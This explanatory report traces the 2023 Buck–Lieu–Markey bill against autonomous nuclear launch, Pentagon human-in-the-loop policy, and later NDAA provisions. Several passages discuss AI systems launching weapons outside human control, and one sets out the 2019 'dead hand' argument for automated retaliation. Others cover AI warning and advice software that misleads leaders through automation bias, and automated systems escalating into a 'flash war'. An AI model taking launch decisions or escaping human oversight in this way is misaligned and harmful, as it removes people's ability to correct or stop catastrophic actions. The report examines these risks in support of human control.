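# The Buck–Lieu Bill on Autonomous Nuclear Launch: Its Reception and Later Policy on Human Control

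## What the 2023 bill said and what Pentagon policy already required

The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023 was a bill in the U.S. Congress that would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system outside meaningful human control. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, introduced it in the House on April 26, 2023, and Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, led a matching bill in the Senate. Neither became law. Six months before Lieu introduced the bill, the Department of Defense had already promised to keep a human involved in decisions on nuclear use, so some critics thought the bill redundant. The overlap between the promise and the bill depends on their wording and on where in the launch process a machine could take over from a person.

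### From warning to launch

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the system of people, sensors, networks and procedures that warns of an attack, informs the president and carries a launch order to the forces. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in it. They also describe its governing "always/never" requirement, which is that the weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never fire otherwise.

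The process starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engines almost at once, as Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons*. Ground stations pass the data to NORAD, the joint U.S.–Canadian warning command; Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars can detect the missiles in mid-flight roughly ten minutes after launch. Warning teams then judge how confident they are that the attack is real.

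Software already does much of this work. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe algorithms that merge the sensor feeds and raise an alert when readings cross preset thresholds. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop (2025) said the system now uses AI mainly for early warning and signals processing. More capable AI might separate warheads from decoys and reduce false alarms. Accounts differ on how much protection the existing cross-checks give. Saltini and colleagues write that two independent kinds of sensor must detect a threat before an alert goes out, but Knight-Boyle warns that a president short of time may decide before the radars have confirmed what the satellites detected.

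In the advice stage that follows, officers bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference, and the president joins if the threat looks real. The STRATCOM commander would probably brief the president on the prepared strike options, which are in a "black book" that a military aide always carries near the president. Planners can also build a new option during a crisis if it involves few weapons. AI could serve here as decision support, meaning software that gathers, filters or interprets information, or suggests options, for a person who decides. Command centers already run programs that present options and their consequences, and Saltini and colleagues expect newer tools to generate and rerank strike options as intelligence arrives. General Anthony Cotton, who commanded STRATCOM in 2025, told Congress that AI would be central to modernizing NC3 but that humans would still make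 the final decision on nuclear use.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to review the information and decide. A machine could make this decision only by replacing the president or by using authority a president had delegated in advance. It could much more easily influence the decision through the warning and advice the president receives, since the president would have little else to go on in so short a time.

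The president then authenticates their identity by reading out a code from a card called the "biscuit." This code does not unlock the weapons. The command center turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons, and can send it within a minute. Automated systems already compose this message once a person has decided. AI could also help route it through jammed or broken networks.

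In the last step, execution, launch crews take sealed codes from a safe and compare them with the codes in the message. Five crews of two officers serve each squadron of fifty land-based missiles, and they "vote" by turning keys at the same moment. Two votes launch the missiles even if the other three crews refuse. The missiles can leave two minutes after the order arrives (submarines need about fifteen), and nobody can recall them. Replacing the crews with software would remove the last people from the chain. Those people are a limited safeguard. Knight-Boyle points out that a crew in a bunker can check that an order is authentic but has almost no basis for judging whether it is lawful.

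### The policy in force in April 2023

Debates about automation in weapons center on two phrases, which the Arms Control Association explains in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. With a human *in the loop*, a system cannot take the critical step unless a person authorizes it. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person responsible for a nuclear weapon is dead, confused or cut off, a system with a human on the loop fires anyway, while one with a human in the loop does nothing.

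In the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, the Pentagon promised that the United States would "in all cases" keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The promise covers the warning and advice a president receives before deciding, as well as the work of the launch crews afterward. It does not specify which actions count as critical, and because a posture review is executive policy, a later administration can rewrite it without asking Congress. Officials also do not always keep to its wording. When Air Force and Space Force officers discussed AI in NC3 at a 2025 symposium, TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* conveyed a weaker standard, that humans must be in "or at least on" the loop.

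The other document in play is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the Pentagon had reissued that January. The word "nuclear" appears nowhere in it, and neither does "loop." It sets rules for weapons with autonomous functions in general, and its main requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It sorts weapons by what the operator does:

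- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. This is close to a human in the loop.
- An *autonomous* weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator."
- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon that lets a person step in and halt it. This is a human on the loop.

The directive required three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense could waive that review in cases of urgent military need. It covered only weapon systems, which seemed to exclude most warning and planning software. It did not ban autonomous nuclear weapons. On its face, it would have required a review panel to consider a proposal for one. The commitment specific to nuclear weapons came from the Posture Review.

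### The bill, clause by clause

The bill opens with nine findings, which explain its purpose but are not binding. They repeat the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon and the sentence from the Posture Review. They also cite the law of war on indiscriminate weapons and on commanders' duty to reduce harm to civilians, along with an argument by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic that robots lack the compassion and judgment to treat people humanely. Another finding notes that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize nuclear use and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The findings also cite similar language from a February 2023 State Department declaration on military AI. The list ends with the effects of a large nuclear war and the claim that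 international humanitarian law makes human control essential in nuclear command.

The bill then states two opinions under the heading "sense of Congress." The first is that autonomous nuclear weapons outside meaningful human control cannot comply with humanitarian law, and the second is that artificial intelligence should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. These opinions have no legal force either.

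Section 4 is the only binding part of the bill. It is a funding prohibition, which forbids an activity by barring federal money for it. No funds, for any fiscal year, could go "to use an autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to "select or engage targets for the purposes of launching a nuclear weapon." The section's heading refers to deploying weapons, but the operative words cover only their use, so they do not clearly stop anyone from designing, building or testing such a system. The prohibition also does not mention artificial intelligence. It applies to any autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control, whether the system uses a neural network or a simple electronic trigger.

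The ban's scope depends on two definitions. The bill gives "autonomous weapons system" the meaning it has in Directive 3000.09 on the date of enactment, which would have prevented the Pentagon from later narrowing the ban by revising its own directive. The Senate text's findings cite the directive's 2012 edition, which was already out of date, but its operative definition is also tied to the date of enactment. "Meaningful human control" means human control of both "the selection and engagement of targets" and "the time, location, and manner of use." The bill does not define "control" itself.

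The bill has no exceptions, emergency waiver or expiry date. It applies even to retaliation after an attack has killed the country's leaders, the case in which planners would find an automatic system most tempting.

### Three imagined systems

The bill would forbid a Pentagon system that launches missiles by itself when sensors report an attack. Such a system would identify the attacker, choose targets accordingly and fire without an operator, so no human would control the time of use. The bill would probably still forbid it if an officer could stop the launch. The directive classes a supervised system as autonomous, and a person who can only veto a launch does not obviously control its time and manner, though a government lawyer could argue otherwise.

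The bill may not cover a version of the same machine in which officers load a fixed target list years in advance and the machine determines only when to fire. The directive's definition of a *semi-autonomous* weapon covers systems that engage targets an operator has already selected, and it expressly lets such systems control the "timing of when to fire." On that reading, the launcher is not an "autonomous weapons system," and Section 4 does not apply to it. This would defeat the bill's evident purpose, and the sense-of-Congress clause supports the opposite reading. But the definition the bill borrows leaves this gap, and an automatic retaliation system with preset targets is a plausible design.

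A president's order to strike would not by itself make it lawful for software to pick the targets, because the ban covers selecting targets as well as launching, and meaningful human control includes control over selection. The bill forbids a launch in which the software's choices go straight into the missiles. If the software proposes a list and officers approve or change it, humans control the selection and the bill permits this. The uncertain case is a planning program that is separate from the weapons and whose list people approve without really checking. The bill's definition covers only systems that can both select and engage targets, so a program that only selects them may escape the ban even though human approval has become a formality.

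The last system only warns the president that an attack is under way. It neither chooses targets nor fires anything, so the bill would not have restricted it, even if its warning were false and the president had no other information. The Posture Review was stricter here, since it included a commitment to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to *informing* the president. The bill would have turned part of the existing policy into law, but it left out the part about informing the president, where AI is already in use.

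### Sponsors and fate

In a press release that the Framingham Source reprinted, the sponsors said they aimed to protect nuclear command from "any future change in policy" that would let AI make launch decisions. Lieu led the bill in the House, with Ken Buck of Colorado and Don Beyer of Virginia as original cosponsors. Markey led it in the Senate, joined by Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders.

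Buck was the only Republican among the four main sponsors; the others were Markey, Lieu and Beyer. In the statement quoted in Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear*, he accepted that the armed forces can properly use AI for national security, but called using it to deploy nuclear weapons without a human chain of command "reckless, dangerous, and should be prohibited." He said humans should have "the final say over the most critical and sensitive military decisions."

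The House bill, H.R. 2894, ended with 25 cosponsors, 20 Democrats and five Republicans. According to the legislative tracker LegiScan, the Republicans besides Buck were Alexander Mooney, Juan Ciscomani, Zachary Nunn and Marcus Molinaro. The Democrats besides Beyer were James McGovern, Jill Tokuda, Mike Levin, Chrissy Houlahan, Ilhan Omar, Brad Sherman, Mark Pocan, Rashida Tlaib, Raul Grijalva, Seth Moulton, Sheila Jackson Lee, Greg Casar, Jamaal Bowman, Val Hoyle, Adam Schiff, Dean Phillips, Seth Magaziner, John Garamendi and Rick Larsen. No Republican cosponsored the Senate version.

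The bill did not advance past committee in either chamber. The House sent it to the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees on the day Lieu introduced it, and LegiScan records no action after that. The Senate version, S. 1394, went to the Armed Services Committee on May 1, 2023, the last step ProPublica lists for it. Both versions lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, marks the measure as defunct.

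The sponsors do not appear to have reintroduced the 2023 bill. A separate Senate bill in the following Congress, S. 4113, would bar the Defense Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the summary on Congress Docket. It would also set limits on domestic surveillance and on autonomous weapons generally. Because its nuclear ban applies to AI rather than to autonomous systems in general, it would not cover a crude electronic trigger that doesn't use AI, which the 2023 bill could.

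## How supporters and critics received the bill

The people who commented on the bill in 2023 mostly agreed that no machine should launch a nuclear weapon, but they disagreed about whether a law would change anything. Specialists have since argued that AI is more likely to do harm through the warnings and advice that reach a president than by firing missiles itself. Two defense academics had argued in 2019 that an automatic retaliation system would make the United States safer.

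### The case for a law

The sponsors' press release, which Framingham Source reprinted, named no outside endorsers. Council for a Livable World, an arms-control advocacy group, endorsed the bill a week after it appeared. The group's executive director, the former congressman John Tierney, feared a launch by mistake and called turning Pentagon policy into law "one more necessary step" in safeguarding the arsenal. He also said the bill followed expert advice to keep a human in the loop "at all stages of the nuclear launch process," but the bill did not cover the warning stage.

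Some members of Congress had more personal reasons. Buck told Colorado Public Radio that everyone had seen the science-fiction films in which AI takes over and fights wars (Kim, *Lawmakers look to prevent AI technology from launching nuclear weapons*). He wanted a human to make these decisions, and "probably more than one," though the bill would not have required a second person. Representative Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, had helped design the command interface for use in a nuclear attack when she was a human factors engineer in the Air Force. She told Selvin (2023), in *Congressman Ted Lieu*, that she and Lieu, also an Air Force veteran, had a "common heritage in making sure that humans are part of the equation."

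In Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, Markey wrote that leaders already have only a few minutes to respond to an apparent attack, and that faulty computer warnings have nearly caused nuclear war several times. He feared that countries would race to automate their forces to respond faster, and that conflicts would then escalate out of control.

Common Dreams (2023) reported the bill alongside a finding from Stanford's AI Index that 36 percent of surveyed AI experts worried about a "nuclear-level catastrophe" from automated systems. That phrase describes the size of a disaster, whatever its cause, so the survey is poor evidence about automated launch systems.

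Supporters also hoped that a law would influence other governments. Kai Bird, co-author of the biography behind the film *Oppenheimer*, endorsed the measure in July 2023, when Markey was offering it as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Bird said it would "send a powerful signal to the world," according to Fox News. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Sofia Guerra (2024), who lobbied Congress for the advocacy group Win Without War, explains that Chinese officials had made nuclear talks conditional on American concessions over Taiwan. She argued that Congress could pass a law without waiting for those talks, and that the law might give them a starting point.

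A foreign government would have trouble checking whether the Pentagon obeyed such a law. In the Atlantic essay *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, Andersen makes the same point about treaties, arguing that compliance is hard to verify because AI development does not require conspicuous missile silos or enrichment plants. But an administration that wanted to abandon the law openly would have to persuade Congress to repeal it, and other governments would probably notice.

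### Whether the law was redundant

The main objection to the bill was that AI launches were "already banned," as The Verge's headline writers acknowledged. In *Lawmakers propose banning AI from singlehandedly launching nuclear weapons*, Robertson joked that the sponsors wanted to make "extra-double-sure" of the ban, but saw reasons to affirm the policy, including the national commission's recommendation cited in the bill's findings. Whether or not the bill passed, its introduction also drew attention to the dangers of current AI and to the sponsors' other nuclear proposals, including one to limit the president's power to start a nuclear war alone.

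Experts who spoke to the Daily Dot were lukewarm. In *Lawmakers introduce legislation to prevent AI from launching a nuke*, Ian Stewart, executive director of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told Thalen that people "generally overplayed" the risk of an AI-launched weapon. He thought a considered American approach might still persuade adversaries to adopt similar policies. Nina Schick, an author on generative AI, called the bill an important step but wanted less focus on robots escaping control and more on the systems already affecting hundreds of millions of people. Thalen rightly added that an out-of-control AI would be unlikely to respect the will of Congress, but a funding prohibition targets the officials who would pay for such a system and switch it on.

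Military officials said they already followed the principle of human control. Kasperowicz (2023), in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand 'human control' in defense policy bill*, cites AI advisers at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, who were discussing tactical decisions. The journalist Joshua Keating said on a Lawfare podcast that staff at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, had similarly told him they were not building Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

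The sponsors replied that policies and assurances can change with the people in office. One assurance soon changed. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that the final version of the State Department declaration cited in the bill's findings dropped its language on human control of nuclear decisions and does not mention nuclear weapons at all. American policy had not changed, since the Nuclear Posture Review still stood, but the officials responsible for the declaration had removed one of the sponsors' examples of that policy without needing a vote.

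In May 2026, the second Trump administration also committed to keeping a human in the loop, in a report to members of the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty before their review conference. The Arms Control Association quotes the commitment as applying "in all cases" to "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 wording had covered "all actions critical to informing and executing" those decisions.

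The new sentence omits "all actions critical to." Lawyers could read it as broader, because officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it not critical, or as looser, because the old wording required a person at each critical action and the new wording might be satisfied by a person somewhere in the process. The Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation, and its drafters probably intended one. They also kept the commitment on informing the president, which the 2023 bill had left out.

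The policy therefore survived the change of administration that the sponsors had worried about, even though their bill had failed. This weakens the claim that a statute was urgent but does not disprove it, because Congress had by then put a related statement of policy into the defense act for fiscal 2025, and a future president could still change the policy.

### AI in warning and advice

John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who formerly directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, considers the automation of launch authority "well understood and relatively easy to proscribe." He worries more that AI will give leaders false confidence in the information they use to make decisions. Shanahan was criticizing international pledges as too narrow and did not discuss the 2023 bill, but his criticism also applies to it.

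His concern rests partly on *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too much. He expects it to be worst when people are short of time, under extreme stress and facing ambiguous evidence, as a president woken by a missile warning would be. For example, one program might wrongly classify some sensor readings as a launch. A second might include the error in its assessment of the crisis, and a third might rank the possible responses based on that assessment. Officers would then brief the president, who would approve an option. There would be a human in the loop because people had approved every critical step, but none of them would have had an independent way to find the mistake.

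Operators of conventional weapons have already made errors of this kind. Guerra cites the Patriot air-defense system, which shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and attributes the losses to misclassification and automation bias. In 1983, by contrast, a Soviet early-warning system mistook glittering clouds over the American Midwest for missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, felt it was a false alarm and, according to Andersen, averted a catastrophe. The 2023 bill would not have stopped the Pentagon from replacing an American officer in the same early-warning role with software.

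Modern AI may well struggle in Petrov's job. Developers have almost no data on real nuclear attacks, so they must train a system on simulations and substitute data. Guerra warns that such a system might mistake an odd radar reflection for a missile, or a routine military exercise for preparations to strike. Researchers have tools for examining how a model reached its answer, but these take time and computing power. Officers who stop to use them may lose the minutes the software was supposed to save.

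Strategic Command wants AI largely for speed and data handling. In October 2024 General Cotton, its commander at the time, said that advanced AI would provide "decision advantage" and could help integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities. He told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making," while keeping it subordinate to human authority. His successor went further in March 2026, calling AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball. Kimball warned that faster operations could weaken human oversight of both decisions and the plans behind them.

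Software that finishes its analysis two minutes sooner improves human control if the president spends those minutes questioning the analysis, but weakens it if commanders come to expect an answer two minutes sooner. Cotton's phrase "accelerate decision-making" could describe either outcome. Guerra also sees a risk in the integration Cotton hoped for, because when conventional and nuclear forces share systems, an enemy may mistake a conventional strike for an attempt to destroy its nuclear weapons.

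A rule limited to the nuclear command system might miss much of AI's influence on nuclear decisions. Shanahan points out that intelligence agencies and conventional forces also use AI, and that their conclusions feed into those decisions. An analyst might use a language model to summarize reports about an enemy's intentions without the president ever learning of it. Andersen imagines language models writing a running account of a crisis, and thinks the wording would influence a president even if the models never recommended anything. An enemy could also interfere with the inputs, for example by faking a video of a leader's statement. At a minimum, Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

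It is unclear how much the nuclear system already uses AI. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate it directly. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's statement that AI would be central to modernizing the system, or with the workshop participants who said that early warning already used it. Some of the conflict may arise because "AI" can refer to a decades-old sorting algorithm or to a large language model.

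Extending the bill to AI used for warning and advice would be difficult. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, which would make false alarms less likely, and a complete ban would give up that benefit. Congress would instead need rules on testing, disclosure and independent checks, which are harder to write than a ban on automatic launch. Guerra supports the narrow law anyway, calling it "essential but insufficient," and would add safety research and confidence-building measures with China. That position seems right, because the bill's failure to address the more likely danger is no reason to leave automatic launch legal.

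### The argument for a "dead hand"

The most direct challenge to the bill's principle came in 2019, four years before the bill. Two academics, Curtis McGiffin of the Air Force Institute of Technology and Adam Lowther of the Louisiana Tech Research Institute, proposed that the United States build a "dead hand," a system that could retaliate even if the country's leaders could not give the order. As Andersen summarizes their reasoning, a president had an hour or more of warning when bombers were the main threat. Land-based missiles and then submarines cut that to the few minutes a president has now, and new missiles might shorten it again. An enemy might eventually hope to kill the president before any order went out. An AI that could make launch decisions at computer speed would remove that hope, and with it the temptation to attack.

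The proposal had a Soviet precedent, usually called Perimeter. According to Andersen, Soviet leaders could activate it during a crisis. If a command center outside Moscow then lost contact with the Kremlin, a machine would check for the flashes and radioactivity of nuclear explosions over the capital. If it detected them, it would launch all the remaining missiles at the United States. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still on "combat duty," and one of his predecessors said in 2018 that it had been improved.

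Guerra instead calls Perimeter *semi-autonomous*, a term she uses for systems in which an operator must approve critical decisions. The difference matters to anyone who treats Perimeter as a model. If she is right, Soviet leaders prepared for the destruction of their government by giving authority in advance to officers who would survive, and a person still had to approve a launch. In Andersen's account, they left the final decision to a machine. Russia has disclosed little about the system.

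Andersen agrees with McGiffin and Lowther that the time for a decision is short, but doubts that an enemy could exploit this. Even after a successful surprise attack on Washington, some American forces, especially the submarines, would probably survive and could retaliate later. That makes such an attack irrational with or without a dead hand. His argument is strong as long as the submarines stay hidden. Shanahan warns that AI may eventually help an enemy find them, which would make retaliation less certain and automating it more attractive. He thinks combining such tracking with automated launch would make a first strike *more* tempting in a crisis.

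A dead hand could also fire by mistake, and the risk grows if several countries have one. Michael Klare, a professor of peace and security studies, has warned of a "flash war," by analogy with the stock-market crashes that trading algorithms can cause in minutes. In Andersen's example, an American system wrongly classifies the sounds of submarines in the South China Sea as preparations for an attack and readies a counterstrike. A Chinese system detects this and readies its own missiles, and the two escalate to a nuclear exchange. Someone in Petrov's role on either side might interrupt the sequence.

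Shanahan was still running the Pentagon's AI center when McGiffin and Lowther published their article. Asked about automation and nuclear weapons, he said he could think of no stronger supporter of military AI than himself, but that nuclear command and control "is the one area I pause."

Political leaders may be less cautious under pressure. In 2018 Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed a game in which players act as the president and cabinet. In the scenario, an enemy is considering a nuclear first strike, and new intelligence suggests that it has a cyberweapon that can cut the president off from the nuclear forces. By the time Andersen wrote in 2023, groups that included former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers had played the game 115 times. Some players gave launch authority to officers at the missile sites.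 In many games, players wanted to automate launch completely and let algorithms decide when to retaliate.

The game has limits as evidence. It is short and deliberately stressful, the players did not have to explain how their automatic system would work or live with the consequences, and Andersen does not report how many games ended this way. But the result helps the bill's supporters on the question of redundancy. In such a crisis, a president could set aside a posture review immediately, but Congress would not have time to repeal a statute. The result also exposes a weakness in the bill, which restricted the use of an autonomous launch system without clearly forbidding the Pentagon to build one. If the Pentagon had one ready, only a spending law would bar a frightened president from turning it on.

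## What Congress put into the defense bills, 2023 to 2026

With their bill stuck in committee, the sponsors turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and often includes measures that would not pass alone. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes it as one of the few bills that Congress treats as "must-pass" every year. It also notes that the Nunn–Lugar program, one of the most successful efforts against nuclear proliferation, began as a proposed NDAA amendment. Each act is named for the fiscal year that starts in October, so Congress debated the fiscal 2024 act in the summer of 2023 and passed it that December.

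### Fiscal 2024: two failed amendments

In July 2023 Lieu in the House and Markey in the Senate each offered the ban as an amendment to the fiscal 2024 defense bill. Kai Bird endorsed Markey's version. Neither amendment became law, but this is only weak evidence that a majority opposed the idea, because members file hundreds of amendments to the defense bill each year and most fail. In December 2024 Sunny Gandhi, a vice president of the advocacy group Encode, said that until then there had been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems," according to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*.

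The 2023 bill had borrowed its definition of an autonomous weapon from Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy. Basumallik and colleagues report that the fiscal 2024 act required the Pentagon to brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why. Congress would therefore hear about a looser rule after it took effect.

### Fiscal 2025: Section 1638

The first law on the subject was Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense act, enacted on December 23, 2024. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, contains a nonbinding sense of Congress and a statement of policy. The statement declares U.S. policy without adding a ban or a penalty.

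The opinion is mostly favorable to AI. It lists opportunities to "strengthen the security of critical strategic communications and early warning networks," to make planning more efficient and so reduce collateral damage, and to model how warheads behave as they age in the stockpile. It also calls for "particular care" to ensure that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise. Encode reads the opinion as allowing AI in early warning, but the text endorses only using AI to secure the warning networks. It leaves open whether software should judge if an attack is real, and it doesn't mention Shanahan's worry that leaders will trust a confident but mistaken assessment.

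The statement of policy is a single sentence, and its main clause is that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards." "Should" is weak here, because Congress normally writes "shall not" or "may not" when it means to forbid something. The section does not define "nuclear safeguards," but the term presumably refers to the measures that stop anyone from firing a weapon by accident or without authority. The rest of the statement names three ways AI might weaken them.

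The provision lists "the functionality of weapons systems," which would cover faulty software that made a missile fire without an order. It also lists "the validation of communications from command authorities," which would cover an AI system that accepted a forged launch order and so compromised the code check that launch crews now perform. The 2023 bill had no equivalent of this clause.

The last is by weakening "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President." A positive human action is a deliberate act that an authorized person must take for an order to be carried out, such as a launch officer turning a key. Software that turned the keys by itself would breach this principle. But the phrase "in execution of" limits the requirement to carrying out the president's decision. The sentence does not require a person to select the targets or to check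 the warning that led the president to decide.

Encode nevertheless described the section as keeping the final authorization of nuclear use "firmly under human control," and AGORA's summary refers to protecting human decision-making. Both descriptions slightly overstate its effect. The sentence is written on the assumption that a president decides, so officials would find it awkward to defend a machine that decided instead, but it does not prohibit such a machine.

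The principle is hard to apply to an automatic retaliation system of the kind McGiffin and Lowther proposed. If an attack killed the president before any order went out, a lawyer could argue that the principle did not apply because there was no presidential decision to execute. Another lawyer could argue that a president who switched the system on in advance had already decided, so the principle would apply and a person would still have to act before the missiles left. The 2023 bill avoided this dispute because its ban did not depend on whether a president had given an order.

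Section 1638 is still law and does not expire with the fiscal year. The U.S. Code includes its statement of policy as a note to the section on nuclear employment strategy, as the copy on the legal reference site CustomsMobile shows, but omits the sense of Congress. A president could not repeal the statement without Congress, and officers who object to a proposed system can cite it.

Section 1638's statement of policy is much weaker than the funding prohibition in the 2023 bill. If the Pentagon wanted to activate an automatic launcher, the 2023 bill would have made it illegal to pay for its use, and a budget official would have had grounds to refuse the money. Under Section 1638, the Pentagon's lawyers could write a memo concluding that the launcher was reliable and did not "compromise" any safeguard. Congress could then hold hearings or pass another law, but it would have no spending rule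 to enforce. A funding ban also rests on Congress's control of federal money, which is probably Congress's strongest ground against a president who claims sole authority over the conduct of war.

Encode says that it "helped develop key aspects" of the section. It says it worked with the offices of both armed services committees and led a coalition that included former defense officials, AI safety researchers and arms-control experts. It names Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, as the measure's champions in Congress. Encode is an advocacy group describing its own success, and it does not say who wrote which words or who insisted on the softer form.

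The fiscal 2025 act also required yearly reports to Congress, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys under Directive 3000.09. If officials ever approved an autonomous nuclear weapon through that process, the defense committees should learn of it from these reports.

### Fiscal 2026: more oversight, but apparently no nuclear rule

The fiscal 2026 act, signed on December 18, 2025, appears to have added nothing on AI in nuclear command. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists no such provision, and neither does the Federation of American Scientists' review of the act's nuclear sections, *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* Both are selective, so either could have left out a minor provision.

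That year Congress made permanent its requirement to deploy at least 400 land-based nuclear missiles, which it had been renewing annually, but it asked only for information about autonomous weapons. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09 for a weapon, and to explain why and how long the waiver is expected to last.

Two other provisions could affect nuclear systems indirectly. Section 1535 created a steering committee on advanced AI, whose report, due by January 31, 2027, must include guardrails for keeping "appropriate human decision-making." Section 1533 required the Pentagon to develop a common way of assessing the AI models it uses. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the section's definition of a major system covers only those with at least 500 users a year in the department, and they warn that some of the most powerful systems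 may have fewer. A program for classifying missile warnings or planning nuclear strikes could easily have fewer than 500 users.

### Fiscal 2027: the ban returns

The idea returned in stronger form in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) attributes the new proposals partly to a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Then, on June 5, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The sponsors had argued that a policy can change with the people in office, and that argument now applied to the directive their bill had relied on.

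Three Senate bills proposed different versions of a nuclear ban. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, sponsored S. 4113, which would ban using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to Congress Docket's summary, the secretary of defense could waive the bill's separate rule on autonomous lethal force, but not the nuclear ban. The secretary could exempt a particular system from that rule for up to a year at a time, after certifying that circumstances were extraordinary and that the system made no more errors than trained operators.

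Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, went further on June 2 with S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI for "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon" as well as for launching or detonating one. The bill has exceptions for some autonomous weapons, such as systems that defend a base against incoming missiles, and a procedure for asking Congress to allow others, but neither applies to the nuclear ban.

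Gillibrand's targeting ban might be broader than the 2023 bill's. The 2023 bill would have let software propose a target list as long as people controlled the final selection. Her wording could forbid that too, because the officers would still be using AI "for the selection of targets." The ban would then outlaw the planning tools that Saltini and colleagues expect will generate and rerank strike options. But the wording could also be read more narrowly, as forbidding only a machine's own choice of targets.

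The bill also addresses the objection that AI used for warning and advice is the more likely danger. It would create a category of "high-consequence" uses and name nuclear command, control and communications as an example. Before such a system was deployed, a senior official would have to confirm that the department had tested it realistically, documented its known failures and prepared a fallback. An identifiable person would need the authority and practical ability to override it and, where technically feasible, enough information to understand its important outputs. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice.

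These are roughly the rules on testing and disclosure that a ban on automatic launch leaves out. But a reluctant secretary might not designate warning software, because nuclear command appears in the definition of a high-consequence use but not in the list of categories that the secretary *must* designate. That list does include AI for nuclear targeting and launch, even though the bill bans it elsewhere. The ban would presumably prevail.

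On June 8, two senior Democrats, Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, introduced the proposal that got furthest. Coons's office said in *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026) that their bill, S. 4707, would prevent the use of AI for "nuclear decision making." The bill would also direct the Pentagon to use AI as much as practicable, which probably made the safeguards easier for Republicans to accept.

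The Senate Armed Services Committee's Republican majority included most of this language in its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee approved the bill in June, 18 to 9. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, voted no because of its $1.15 trillion cost, though it included parts of his proposals on autonomous weapons.

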